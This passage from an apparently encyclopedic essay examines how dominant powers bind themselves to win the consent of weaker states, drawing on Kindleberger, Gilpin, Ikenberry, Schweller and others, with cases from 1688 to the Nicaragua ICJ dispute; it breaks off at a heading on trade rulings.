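# Self-binding by a dominant power and the problem of restraining the restrainer

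## Why would the strongest state need to restrain itself?

Self-binding means that a dominant power deliberately makes its own future use of power harder, more damaging to itself, or impossible. A dominant power, or hegemon, is a state much stronger than any other, able to shape and enforce international rules without being a world government. Most scholarship on hegemons concerns Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945.

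The problem of restraining the restrainer arises because states have no government above them. If the rules between them need an enforcer, the job tends to fall to the strongest state, and then nobody is left to enforce the rules on that state.

### Why order might need a dominant power

Hegemonic stability theory holds that an open and stable world economy depends on one leading state. It grew out of the economist Charles Kindleberger's 1973 argument that the Great Depression was so deep because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States would not. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) sets out the reasoning. Stability is a public good, which means that countries benefit from it whether or not they have paid, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay, and together they supply too little. A large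 enough state may supply it anyway. Kindleberger wanted that state to keep its market open to goods nobody else would buy, lend abroad when times were bad, and provide cash in a panic. Other states go along because they benefit and because the leader bears more than its share of the cost.

Gilpin (1987), in *The Political Economy of International Relations*, kept Kindleberger's idea of a stabilising state but gave that state a more selfish motive. It builds an open order because the order serves its own interests. It writes the rules, polices cheating and supplies the currency in which others trade. It can open its market to friends and close it to enemies, or cut off finance and technology, and it profits from issuing money that foreigners want to hold. Gilpin pointed out that it can use these same powers to exploit other states. Yet it cannot compel other powerful states to follow the rules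 of an open economy. They follow the rules because they gain from trade and accept the leader's standing as legitimate, and the system weakens if they come to see the leader's conduct as self-serving. The political scientist David Lake takes this point further. As Ikenberry summarises Lake's view in *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, outright coercion is rare among states, so the leader's authority needs explaining.

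Robert Keohane, another political scientist, coined the theory's name in 1980 but didn't believe it. His 1984 book *After Hegemony* argued that a dominant power itself depends on unequal cooperation, which it has to maintain. It can help found international regimes, the shared principles, rules and procedures that govern an area such as trade. But regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the power that founded them. The logic of public goods doesn't require a single supplier either, since a few states acting together could provide them. On this account, states comply largely because the rules help them get what they want from one another, regardless of which state is strongest.

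The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Stephen Krasner, one of its founders, tested it on trade from 1820 to the 1970s and could explain only three of six periods, and Cohen reports a similar result from a study of monetary systems. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, revisited the 1970s forecast that American decline would close the world economy. The American share of the industrial democracies' output had fallen from about 58 per cent in 1953 to about 40 per cent in 1970, but it then stopped falling, and world trade kept growing faster than output. This is a poor test of the theory, because neither the predicted closure nor much of the predicted decline happened. A dominant power seems to help maintain order, but is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for it. That weaker claim is enough to raise the question of self-binding, because when one state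 does most of the enforcing, every other state has a stake in how it behaves.

### The enforcer's exemption

A state that can enforce a rule on others can usually exempt itself from it. In *What comes after America's retreat?*, the economic historian Skidelsky (2026) argues that the post-war rules formally applied to all nations, but the United States remained free to break them when it suited because nothing outside it could stop it.

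*Hegemonic International Law* (Vagts 2001) describes several ways a dominant state can escape legal limits without openly defying them. It can stay out of a treaty it dislikes and then declare that the convenient parts are customary law, binding on everyone. It can prevent a custom from forming by withholding its assent. It can also write vague terms and interpret them itself. For example, a 1903 treaty gave the United States the right to intervene in Cuba to maintain a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty", and Washington would judge what was adequate. Vagts did not think a hegemon would want to do without law altogether. It has to tell other states what it expects of them, and its traders need rules as much as other countries' traders do.

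*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) describes two things weaker states fear from a state that has just won a great war. It may dominate them, using its lead to win every dispute, or it may abandon them, withdrawing and leaving them exposed. Easing one fear can worsen the other, since close ties to the dominant state make abandonment less likely but domination easier. Both fears apply to the United States today. In Skidelsky's reading, its National Security Strategy of December 2025 gives up underwriting Europe's conventional defence while asserting control over the western hemisphere.

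States that fear the strongest state can band together against it, as in traditional balance-of-power politics. They can also stay out of its institutions and hope for better terms once it declines, or they can comply grudgingly and cheat. In each case, the dominant state must buy or force cooperation that it might have had by consent.

It is unclear how often weaker states really resist. In 1979 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution against "hegemonism" with only the United States and three other members opposed, but such a vote carries little risk, and Vagts thought the American objection probably had more to do with the text's condemnation of Zionism. Ikenberry saw very little sign in the 1990s that other states were organising against American power, though it was greater than any state had held for centuries. He argues that the United States had reassured them by tying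 itself into institutions, but a sceptic could answer that they were simply too weak to resist.

### Weakness, restraint and binding

A credible commitment would reassure them. This is a promise that others have reason to believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest, or because breaking it will be impossible. A leader may make a promise sincerely and still give others little to rely on, since circumstances and leaders change. Credibility depends on the choice that whoever holds power will face when breaking the promise would benefit them.

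A state binds itself only when it does something now that changes the choice it will face later, for instance by giving another party a veto over its fleet or arranging to lose something valuable if the fleet sails. People often confuse this with weakness or present restraint. A state without a navy does not blockade its neighbours, but its inaction does not show what it would do with one. A state with a large navy may decline to blockade anyone this year, for good reasons and in good faith, and remain just as free to do so next year.

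Foreign governments may take a state's long run of good behaviour as proof that it has bound itself, when it has merely had no strong reason to misbehave. Domestic opponents of a commitment may call it weakness, though a state can bind itself in one respect and remain powerful in every other.

### The king and the lender

A loan to a king shows why anyone powerful would want to bind themselves. Suppose a king needs £100 for a venture that will bring in £150, and a lender would supply it in return for £110 a year later. If the king repays the loan, he gains £40 and the lender gains £10. But once he has the £150, he does better by keeping all of it, and he can do so because he commands the judges and the soldiers. The lender foresees this and refuses to lend, so the king's power to repudiate the debt costs him the £40. A more emphatic promise would not help. He needs a way to make repudiation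 impossible, or to make it cost him more than £110.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) finds this pattern in seventeenth-century England. The early Stuart kings could not borrow enough from willing lenders on acceptable terms, so they extracted "forced loans" under threat and repaid them when they pleased. In 1604–05 the Crown took £111,891, nominally for a year, and it still owed £20,363 at the end of 1609. It did not repay a 1617 loan until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. None of this made the Crown rich, since Parliament withheld taxes from kings it did not trust, which left them shorter of money and more willing to seize it.

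In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and rewrote the terms of royal power. The Crown now needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan or raise a tax, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament, where the wealthy sat, could also audit government spending. Between 1688 and 1697, government borrowing rose more than tenfold, and William used the money to fight a major war against France. He could do more than James despite having fewer formal powers. The Crown's more credible promise to repay was not the only reason borrowing rose, because Parliament had also agreed to vote enough tax to put the government on a sound footing, which made it a safer borrower.

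A concern for reputation might not have been enough to restrain the Stuarts. A ruler who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay, and North and Weingast accept that medieval rulers mostly did. The incentive failed in two kinds of case. Some rulers found another source of funds. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. Other rulers were fighting for survival and so put little value on future credit. The first kind of case should worry anyone who deals with a dominant state, because such a state has more potential partners than anyone else and so has less to lose by cheating one of them.

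The English settlement held partly because Parliament had already dethroned two kings and could plausibly do it again. A dominant state faces no body with that power, which is a large gap in the comparison. Game theorists who study commitment have therefore had to ask what else could make such a state keep its promises.

### The power to bind oneself

The general point behind the king's predicament comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a man wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, but the seller knows this and will hold out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house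 is worth to him. Once the seller sees the contract, he can only take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer is better off for having given up the option of paying more.

The bet works only if the seller can see it and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling noted that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and the haggling would then be between the seller and the third party. If the seller has also made a bet never to accept less than $19,000, there is no sale.

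Schelling's buyer limits his own choices to take more from the other side, whereas a king seeking a loan must limit his so that he will take less. Both change their own later incentives in a way the other party can observe before deciding what to do, but the king's peaceable use is the one that matters for a dominant power. Schelling knew this use too, and decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that ancient enemies exchanged hostages and married their sons and daughters to each other. A king whose daughter lives in his rival's palace has given the rival a reason to believe in the peace. Ikenberry's theory of "strategic restraint" applies the same bargain to victorious powers, which accept limits on their strength now in return for an order that others will accept for longer.

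### Breaches that can be repaired and breaches that cannot

How reliable a commitment needs to be depends on what happens if it fails. In the ordinary international order, the damage from a broken promise can often be repaired. A government that raises a tariff in breach of a treaty can lower it again, and the states it cheated can retaliate in the meantime or wait for a new government. The English Crown had been a notorious defaulter, but within a decade of 1688 it was borrowing heavily. Some breaches cause deaths, which no later settlement can undo. But the relationship between the states survives, and the prospect of future dealings is a large part of what keeps governments honest.

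An irreversible action is different because it permanently removes options from everyone who comes later. A nuclear war that ended civilisation would be the clearest example. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, would work out what future it wants before taking irreversible steps. Somebody might have to stop impatient states from taking those steps early, and anyone strong enough to do that might also be strong enough to take them. Concern for reputation offers little protection here, because it restrains a borrower who will need another loan, and a final breach leaves no future dealings to protect. The threat of punishment also fails if the act disables those who would have punished it. A moneylender who suspects that one king in twenty will default can charge all twenty a little more interest and still make a profit. Nobody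 can spread the risk of a final breach in that way, because no business would continue afterwards to make up the loss.

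## How do victorious powers win consent by binding themselves?

The best-known theory of how a dominant power wins consent comes from Ikenberry, who studied what the winners of great wars did next. He took up the question in 1991–92, just after the Cold War ended, when a senior official asked him for a memorandum on what had followed earlier wars. He was then working in the State Department's planning office. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998) and, at greater length, in *After Victory*, he argued against the many scholars who expected America's alliances to weaken without a Soviet enemy.

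### The bargain after a war

A great war destroys the old rules as well as the losers' armies, and it leaves the winner with what Ikenberry calls a windfall of power. The winner can dominate other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they will accept. To build such an order, it has to convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

A victorious power wins consent by offering weaker states a bargain. It agrees to work within the same institutions as everyone else, to give up some of what it could take now, and to let weaker states argue their case before it acts. In return, they agree to join the order and to stay in it once they have recovered. Ikenberry describes institutions as a means of political control, which the leader uses to lock other states into arrangements that suit it. He also notes that the United States after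 1945 tried to tie others down while leaving itself as free as it could.

*Democracy, Institutions, and American Restraint* (Ikenberry, 2002) gives two reasons why a leader would accept limits on its power. First, a leader that rules by threats and bribes has to keep making them, whereas states that have come to see the rules as their own need less watching. Second, a leader may expect to grow weaker. Institutions it founds at the height of its power may go on protecting its interests afterwards, so it can give up some gains now in return for that later protection.

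Ikenberry thinks weaker states usually won't do better by holding out for better terms until they are stronger, because a country rebuilding after a war needs help at once. Without an agreement, it would have to bargain on strength alone when it has very little. With one, it also has to do less to prepare for being dominated or abandoned. The two sides can trade because the weaker states want gains early and the leader is willing to wait for its own.

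### When restraint pays

Suppose a state has just won a war and expects its lead to shrink over the next five periods. If it dominates the other states, it extracts 10 units of benefit in the first period, then 8, 6, 4 and 2 as they recover, and it spends 2 units per period on coercion. If it strikes a bargain with them, it receives 6 units per period and spends 0.5 on running the institutions.

| Period | Domination, after costs | Bargain, after costs |
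|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Total | 20 | 27.5 |

Both policies bring in 30 before costs, so the leader loses nothing overall by taking less early and more later. Its whole gain of 7.5 comes from spending less on coercion. If its power did not decline, domination would bring in 10 every period and yield 40 after costs. The bargain would still yield 27.5, because the leader would give up 20 in income to save 7.5 on coercion.

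A leader's incentive to bind itself therefore depends largely on whether it expects to decline. Ikenberry accepts this in his 2002 chapter, writing that a leader's incentive to conserve its power will disappear if it calculates that it will stay on top for the foreseeable future. The cost of coercion could be a sufficient reason by itself only if it were very high. In the example, it would have to exceed 4.5 a period before a leader with undiminished power preferred the bargain.

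The leader must also be patient. After three periods, domination still leads restraint by 18 to 16.5, so a government that cares only about the next few years has no reason to choose restraint. The leader might prefer to dominate for two periods and offer the bargain in the third, which would yield 30.5. But by then the others would have less need of a bargain, which is why Ikenberry emphasizes the moment just after a war.

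The example also shows when each side would be tempted to cheat. After signing, the leader could gain 2.5 in the first period and 0.5 in the second by returning to domination. By the fourth and fifth periods, the other states would be tempted, because they are still giving the leader 6 when it could extract only 4 or 2 by force. The institutions therefore have to restrain the leader at the beginning and the other states at the end. Ikenberry calls such institutions "sticky", meaning that they continue to shape what states do after the balance of power that produced them has changed. If institutions only reflected the current balance of power, the leader would give up early gains for protection that disappeared when it was needed.

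### What could hold the leader to its side

Historians had noticed long before Ikenberry that states use alliances to control their allies. In a 1975 essay on alliances between 1815 and 1945, Paul Schroeder argued that states often formed them mainly to influence an ally's policy. He called such alliances pacts of restraint, or tools of management. In 1995 the political scientist Joseph Grieco applied similar reasoning to the plan for a European currency, which Germany's partners could see as a way to gain a say over policies that Germany would otherwise make alone.

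Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, called the general practice "co-binding". Liberal states lock one another into institutions that constrain them all, instead of arming against one another. Binding can also be asymmetrical, with one side doing most of the constraining, which they regarded as typical of hegemony or empire. They hoped to show that states could escape the insecurity of having no common government without submitting to a ruler.

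One way to bind a state is to make leaving harder. In an ordinary defensive alliance, a government promises to fight if a third party attacks its partner, and it can abandon the alliance by changing its mind. The United States, Canada and ten European states founded NATO in 1949, and its members also planned their forces together, set up an international command and created a standing process for making political and military decisions. Six European countries later pooled their coal and steel industries, which they would have needed for another war against one another. A state can still leave such arrangements, but it has to replace what it shared.

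Binding also depends on what outsiders can see. Many officials and legislators argue at length over American foreign policy, while an opposition party and an independent press look for weaknesses. Ikenberry argues that this transparency reduces surprises and helps other governments judge whether a commitment is serious. Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*, a historian's review of *After Victory*, was less impressed by democracies, recalling that nineteenth-century European statesmen often grew exasperated with English governments that could not commit their successors. Voters in an open political system have regular opportunities to reverse a commitment, even if foreigners may see the reversal coming.

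Weaker states can also influence the leader's decisions, through what Ikenberry calls "voice opportunities". Foreign governments and companies have no vote in Washington, but they can lobby Congress, the departments and American firms, and they can raise objections in joint institutions. From 1993 the Clinton administration tried to make Japan accept numerical targets for imports, and it threatened sanctions over cars. Japan largely resisted, with help from protests by the European Union, even though the end of the Cold War and a Japanese slump had apparently increased America's relative power. The new World Trade Organization strengthened Japan's position, since Japan could ask it to declare unilateral American sanctions illegal. This is reasonable evidence that access and rules can limit a leader's power in a trade dispute, where losing does the leader little harm.

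According to Ikenberry, institutions become harder to replace as they age. Economists say a choice has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable the longer people stick with it. New institutions are costly to set up, officials learn to work with the old ones, and businesses and other organisations form around them. Ikenberry compares this to Microsoft's software, which became hard to abandon once many other programs depended on it, whether or not its users liked it. But this explains an order's survival better than its leader's good behaviour, since the strongest member may still be free to ignore the rules of an order that is too hard to replace.

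### Three kinds of order

If these mechanisms work, they lower the "returns to power", or how much a state can gain by exploiting a momentary advantage. Ikenberry takes the idea from domestic politics. A party that wins an election gets to govern, but it is not allowed to use the army to punish its opponents or the tax authorities to ruin them. The losers can accept defeat because their losses are limited and temporary.

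Ikenberry calls an international order constitutional to the extent that its institutions limit what winners can do. In a balance-of-power order, only the arms and alliances of other states hold back a strong state. In a hegemonic order built on coercion, the leader controls the others with threats and rewards, and they have no institutional means of limiting it. Real orders can mix these types. Ikenberry describes the Western order after 1945 as a liberal hegemony with constitutional features, and he concedes that no post-war settlement has fully matched his model. He also accepts that limits between states are never as firm as those within a country.

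Roberts complained that institutions sometimes reduce the returns to power and sometimes don't, and asked what makes the difference. Ikenberry names two conditions. The first is the size of the power gap. A leader far ahead of the others can give up more in the short term, and the others have more to fear from a leader without limits. The second is democracy, because he thinks democracies can make commitments that are more visible and harder to undo. His main historical cases are the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945.

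### 1815 and 1919

The peacemakers of 1648 and 1713 had mostly tried to prevent domination by dividing and balancing power. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was the leading state, and the victors sought to tie the great powers together. They considered a general guarantee of security but could not agree on one. Instead they accepted the system usually known as the Concert of Europe, which Roland, another historian who reviewed the book, summarises as permanent diplomacy by conference. Britain restrained its own use of power in return for the other powers' commitment to this system.

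Ikenberry sees "traces" of constitutional order in this arrangement and blames its limits on the kinds of government involved, because monarchies could not easily make commitments that others would trust. His chief example is Tsar Alexander I of Russia, whose foreign policy was highly personal and eccentric. Roberts thought "democracy" an odd word for Britain at the time, a point Ikenberry acknowledged. Roberts also asked why the book passed over the congresses of 1856 and 1878, since the Concert managed the rivalry over the declining Ottoman Empire for about half a century without a major war. If so, states that were mostly undemocratic restrained one another for a long time, and democracy is at most helpful for such restraint.

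In 1919 conditions looked better. Most of the Western victors were democracies, and President Woodrow Wilson offered them the League of Nations, in which states would jointly uphold the peace. European leaders worried that the United States would dominate or abandon them, and tried to secure a definite American commitment to their security. They accepted the League, but the US Senate rejected it, and the United States never joined.

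Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach. He attributes its failure mainly to Wilson's stubborn ideas about law and institutions, the poor use of American power and missed opportunities, though the allies also had conflicting interests. That may be right, but it is convenient for his theory because it treats the failure as an accident. The Senate's part in the failure also counts against a simple link between democracy and credibility, because the division of power that gives foreigners many people to lobby also gave Wilson's opponents the means to stop him.

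It is also unclear how strong the American position was. Roberts pointed out that demobilisation dissolved American military power almost overnight, when discussion of the peace treaties had hardly begun. Ikenberry agrees that the United States was in a far weaker position in 1919 than in 1945. This supports his claim about the power gap but makes 1919 a less useful test of what an overwhelmingly strong state will do.

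### 1945

George Kennan, a senior State Department planner, estimated in 1948 that the United States had about half the world's wealth and 6.3 per cent of its population. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and alliances in Asia. No previous state had been so dominant after a great war or had built so many institutions.

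The Americans first offered a system of free trade that would largely run itself. The British and other Europeans feared another depression and wanted more room to manage their economies. The United States used its money to press them, and in 1946 it lent to Britain on the condition that Britain let holders of sterling convert it into other currencies. But the United States also conceded a great deal in the final arrangements. When it offered Europe reconstruction aid under the Marshall Plan, Kennan wanted the Europeans to take responsibility for the plan as their own. Ikenberry's 2002 chapter treats these compromises as evidence that American officials wanted agreement and were willing to make concessions to get it.

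The Europeans asked for the American security commitment because they had come to fear abandonment more than domination. The United States hesitated before promising to defend them or keeping troops in Europe. Lord Ismay, NATO's first secretary general, joked that the alliance's purpose was to keep the Russians out, the Germans down and the Americans in. Ikenberry judges 1945 his strongest case because it met both conditions, a huge power gap and democratic governments on both sides of the bargain.

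The binding was far from equal. Deudney and Ikenberry call West Germany and Japan "semi-sovereign" because both accepted constitutional limits on their armed forces and depended on institutions led by others. Both also renounced nuclear weapons while the United States kept its own, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later extended this inequality to most of the world. Deudney and Ikenberry describe the two countries' renunciation as voluntary, but Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, presents West Germany's acceptance of non-nuclear status in 1963 as his main example of Europeans deferring to the United States out of fear.

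Trachtenberg, a historian of the Cold War, disputes much else in Ikenberry's account. He argues that President Franklin Roosevelt did not plan a club of democracies. In 1942 Roosevelt told the Soviet foreign minister that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and possibly China should act as the world's policemen, while every other country disarmed. The four would blockade a state that threatened the peace, and bomb it if it still refused to give way. No one would have been able to restrain the four themselves. In his later books, Ikenberry describes the building of the post-war order as a "rolling" process, which fits the evidence better than a single design.

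The more important dispute is over how far NATO bound the United States. Trachtenberg accepts that it made American withdrawal less likely, because a formal alliance of many countries was a stronger commitment than an American promise to defend West Germany would have been. But he doubts that it stopped the United States from using its power to get its way. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–62, American officials planned with Britain and France in case the Soviets cut off the city, but they were prepared to act without either ally. They had also set up a separate American command in Europe so that they could act alone.

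The Europeans sometimes defeated American plans. In 1950 the United States wanted West Germany to rearm quickly and threatened not to send combat troops to Europe if its allies refused. They refused anyway, and Washington changed course. In 1954 France rejected a treaty for a joint European army that the Eisenhower administration badly wanted. Trachtenberg thinks the allies could do this because the United States needed their cooperation against the Soviet Union, and that NATO's rules mattered little.

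Trachtenberg's evidence still leaves room for a weaker version of Ikenberry's claim. He notes that the firm American commitment let countries such as France oppose the United States without much fear that it would abandon them. The threat to leave is one of a protector's best means of getting its way. By making that threat less believable, the United States gave up some of its power to dominate, even if NATO placed few direct limits on its actions.

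### After the Cold War

While the Soviet Union existed, it was hard to tell whether Western states stuck together because of their institutions or because of a common enemy. The question became easier to test after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, expected NATO to weaken and the old rivalries to return. Others expected America's allies to turn against it because it was now far more powerful than any rival.

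Neither happened in the decade Ikenberry examined. NATO survived and took in new members, and in 1996 the United States and Japan reaffirmed and expanded their alliance. Ikenberry also believes that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO with so little resistance partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. If he is right, binding reassured an adversary as well as allies. However, Soviet leaders had few good alternatives by then, so it is hard to know how much the reassurance mattered.

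The survival of the alliances is a success for Ikenberry's theory, but other theories can explain it too. Some realists argued that the United States was simply too strong to oppose, or that it had bought its allies' support. Josef Joffe, in *Defying History and Theory*, a chapter in the same 2002 book as Ikenberry's, put more weight on the services the United States provided. He argued that other states tolerated its power because they wanted someone to deter aggressors and keep trade open. If he is right, it matters much less whether the United States has bound itself. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubted that such institutions effectively limit a dominant state at all.

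### A wide lead and a lasting one

Ikenberry claims that a wide power gap favours binding and that a leader binds itself because it expects to decline. These claims are compatible, though they seem to conflict, if the lead is both wide and temporary. A wide lead gives the winner more to offer and the others more reason to accept, and the winner has a reason to make the offer if it expects to lose that lead.

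The American lead in 1945 was at least partly of this kind, because much of it came from the destruction of other countries' economies. As those economies recovered, partly with American money, the United States' share of the industrial democracies' output fell for a time. It is less certain that American officials acted because they foresaw this. In his 1948 memorandum, Kennan called for relationships that would let the United States "maintain this position of disparity", which suggests that he thought the lead could be lost but hoped to keep it.

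In the 1990s only one of the two conditions held. The American lead was even wider, but no rival seemed likely to close it soon. Existing institutions might have lasted anyway, because so many people had come to depend on them. But by Ikenberry's reasoning, the United States had less reason to accept new limits, and in early 2001 the Bush administration rejected a series of international agreements. A state whose lead was both overwhelming and permanent would have no decline to insure against. Its only remaining reason for restraint in his theory would be that coercion takes effort and resources, and it might take less of both if the other states became too weak to resist.

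## Do institutions hold the strong state that made them?

Even a leading state with good reasons to bind itself needs something that can constrain it. Schweller's 2001 review of *After Victory* praised the book as a "hugely successful first step" in explaining how victorious powers had used strategic restraint, but he doubted that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) could constrain such a state.

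### Schweller's dilemma

Schweller argued that an international institution is either a tool of strong states or independent of them. If it is a tool, it can bind weaker members, because a strong state backs its rules, but it does not bind the state that uses it. If it is independent, it cannot make a strong state obey. Schweller therefore thought that the institution Ikenberry's theory needs, one both independent of the leader and able to bind it, was impossible.

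Within a country, an institution can restrain a government more powerful than itself. A supreme court has no army, but presidents usually obey it because officials might refuse to carry out an unlawful order and voters might punish whoever gave it. An international institution could bind a strong state in the same way if enough people inside that state were willing to act on the institution's rulings. Schweller's dilemma therefore depends on the factual claim that too few of them will.

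Schweller also argued that America's allies had not turned against it after the Soviet Union collapsed because they trusted its intentions. In his view, the industrial democracies shared America's goals and values, and the country had "little history of imperialism or greedy expansion". Cubans, who had lived under an American right of intervention, might have disagreed, but Schweller was explaining the behaviour of rich allies with better experiences of American power. He thought NATO lasted because its members were already at peace with one another, and that it did little to produce that peace.

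He gave several examples of the United States ignoring those allies. In 1956 the Eisenhower administration refused to support Britain and France when they attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal. The Kennedy administration adopted a military strategy for NATO that the Europeans opposed, and President Nixon opened relations with China without consulting Japan. The allies could not control American policy on questions that mattered to them. But Ikenberry claims that binding protects allies from domination and abandonment, and these cases are only indirect evidence about that. At Suez, the United States was also upholding the United Nations Charter against two allies that had broken it.

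### Before the moment of decision

Two other American political scientists took up the argument in 2002, in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters between Jervis, Nau and Schweller. Robert Jervis agreed that institutions are too weak to stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules. He thought Schweller was wrong to look only at the moment of decision, because by then an institution may already have changed what the leaders want and what they can do.

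Institutions can restrain a state by affecting its capabilities. Britain, Germany and the United States did not use chemical weapons on the battlefield in the Second World War, partly because their armed forces disliked these weapons and had neglected them between the wars. Leaders who might have wanted to use them had little worth using. Jervis thought NATO had similarly made a nuclear bomb less attractive to West Germany by meeting many of its needs for security and status, partly through a group in which allies discussed nuclear policy.

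Institutions can also create their own supporters. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war treaty that preceded the WTO, lowered tariffs, and trade grew, as did the number of people at home who wanted more of it. Governments also became used to a mild form of international adjudication, which made the stronger WTO possible. Leaders' preferences can change too. When Soviet leaders discussed sending troops into Poland in December 1981, the hard-line ideologue Mikhail Suslov argued that their years of peace diplomacy had made intervention impossible.

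The effect on capabilities would be the most useful of these against a dominant power, because it works even on leaders who want to break the rule. But Jervis's examples do not show an international institution limiting the capabilities of the strongest state. The armed forces' own attitudes kept chemical weapons out of use, and West Germany was one of the weaker parties to the post-war bargain. Jervis conceded that the United States is powerful and insular enough to resist much of this influence, and that this helps explain why Schweller is "more convincing than Ikenberry".

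Henry Nau thought that Ikenberry and Schweller both underrated how much the type of state matters. By Ikenberry's own account, binding institutions are most likely when the power gap is very wide and the states are democracies. If so, power and democracy explain most of the outcome. Schweller's appeal to benign intentions is also hard to reconcile with realism, which normally expects great powers to expand when they can. Nau argued that liberal democracies share standards about when a government may use force, and so find one another's armies less alarming. He added that undemocratic leaders can build durable institutions too. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, had strong institutions but was nothing like a constitutional order.

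Schweller replied to Nau that being a liberal democracy determines very little about a country's foreign policy. As a democracy, the United States has both avoided alliances and led them, and both protected its industries and promoted free trade. He argued that a political struggle decides the national interest, and that the result can change. He also denied that the United States had been restraining itself. Since the Cold War it had enlarged NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and two wars in the Balkans.

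This reply weakens Schweller's own explanation. If a democracy's aims depend on who wins a political struggle, its benign intentions may not last, and its allies would have good reason to want something firmer to rely on.

Schweller objected that Jervis's argument is very hard to disprove. Whenever a state breaks a rule, Jervis can say that it would have broken more rules without the institution. Schweller therefore proposed a test. If institutions gradually reshape their members, states should break the rules less often over time, even while the dominant power is declining. If states break the rules more often once the dominant power is clearly in decline, the institutions probably had little effect independent of its power.

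### Joining without being reassured

Ikenberry treats weaker states' willingness to join an order as a sign that the leader has reassured them, but they may join because the leader has made staying out worse. Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that strong states can worsen a weaker state's alternatives just by going ahead without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Mexico's economic relationship with the United States is worth 10 to Mexico. The United States then signs a trade agreement with Canada that draws away investment, and the value falls to 7. If joining the agreement would raise it to 8, Mexico will ask to join, even though it ends up worse off than before and nobody has threatened it. Gruber interpreted Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement in roughly this way. If he was right, Mexico's consent is weak evidence that the United States had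 accepted any limits.

The realist John Mearsheimer went further in the 1990s, arguing that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. Keohane and Lisa Martin asked in 1995 why major states would then put so much money and reputation into them. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers disliked realism and preferred a more congenial theory. Schweller's dilemma suggests a better answer, that strong states invest in institutions because they help them control others.

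Charles Glaser, another realist, accepts that breaking an agreement can damage a powerful state's reputation and make others less willing to cooperate. But when the stakes are high enough, the gain from breaking it may far outweigh this damage, especially since governments care less about the future than the present. Weaker states most need protection when the stakes are high, for example when a protector is deciding whether to fight a major war for them. Glaser also notes that Britain and France did not trust a purely European institution to restrain a rearmed West Germany and wanted American power in Europe as well. In his view, weaker states join such alliances knowing the risk, because the alliance protects them from a state they fear more.

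In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Brooks and Wohlforth reached a similar conclusion without intending to. They had planned a paper arguing that realism explained the constraints on the United States less well than other theories did, but they never finished it. They found that the other theories either did not imply strong constraints or implied constraints for which there was little evidence in the American case. Their conclusion is more persuasive because they had expected the opposite. *World Out of Balance* also argues that a state has different reputations in different areas, so breaking a promise about arms control need not make others doubt its promises about trade. If that is right, reputation restrains a dominant power less than Ikenberry's argument requires.

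### The Security Council and the World Court

The United States has often clashed with rules it helped to write, so its record can test these arguments. The United Nations Security Council can order every member state to cut off trade with an aggressor, and can authorise war. But its five permanent members, the United States, Britain, China, France and Russia, can each veto any such decision. A permanent member that uses its veto to protect itself breaks no rule and suffers only embarrassment. The Council fits Schweller's description of a tool almost exactly. It is a weak test of Ikenberry's theory, though, because its founders never meant it to coerce the permanent members.

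The International Court of Justice, which decides legal disputes between states, is a better test because it is independent. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA had Nicaragua's harbours mined. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946 and promised six months' notice of any change. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued, the United States declared that it was excluding Central American disputes with immediate effect.

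The Court held the United States to its notice period and decided to hear the case. The United States stopped taking part and then withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the judges ruled that the United States had broken the international rules against intervention and the use of force and owed reparations. The House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the Contras two days earlier, and the judgment did not stop the funding.

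A state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, and in October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. The General Assembly urged compliance by 94 votes to 3 but could not require it. The United States never paid, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, on much better terms with it, dropped the claim.

This case supports both sides of Schweller's dilemma. The independent Court could not make the United States obey, and the United States could block the Council, which had the legal power to enforce the ruling. America's main allies didn't punish it either, since Britain and France abstained in the Council. Ikenberry could reply that his theory is about relations among Western democracies, and that Nicaragua was never a party to their bargain. That would save the theory, but he would have to admit that the restraint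 doesn't extend to everyone the leader can harm.

### Trade rulings

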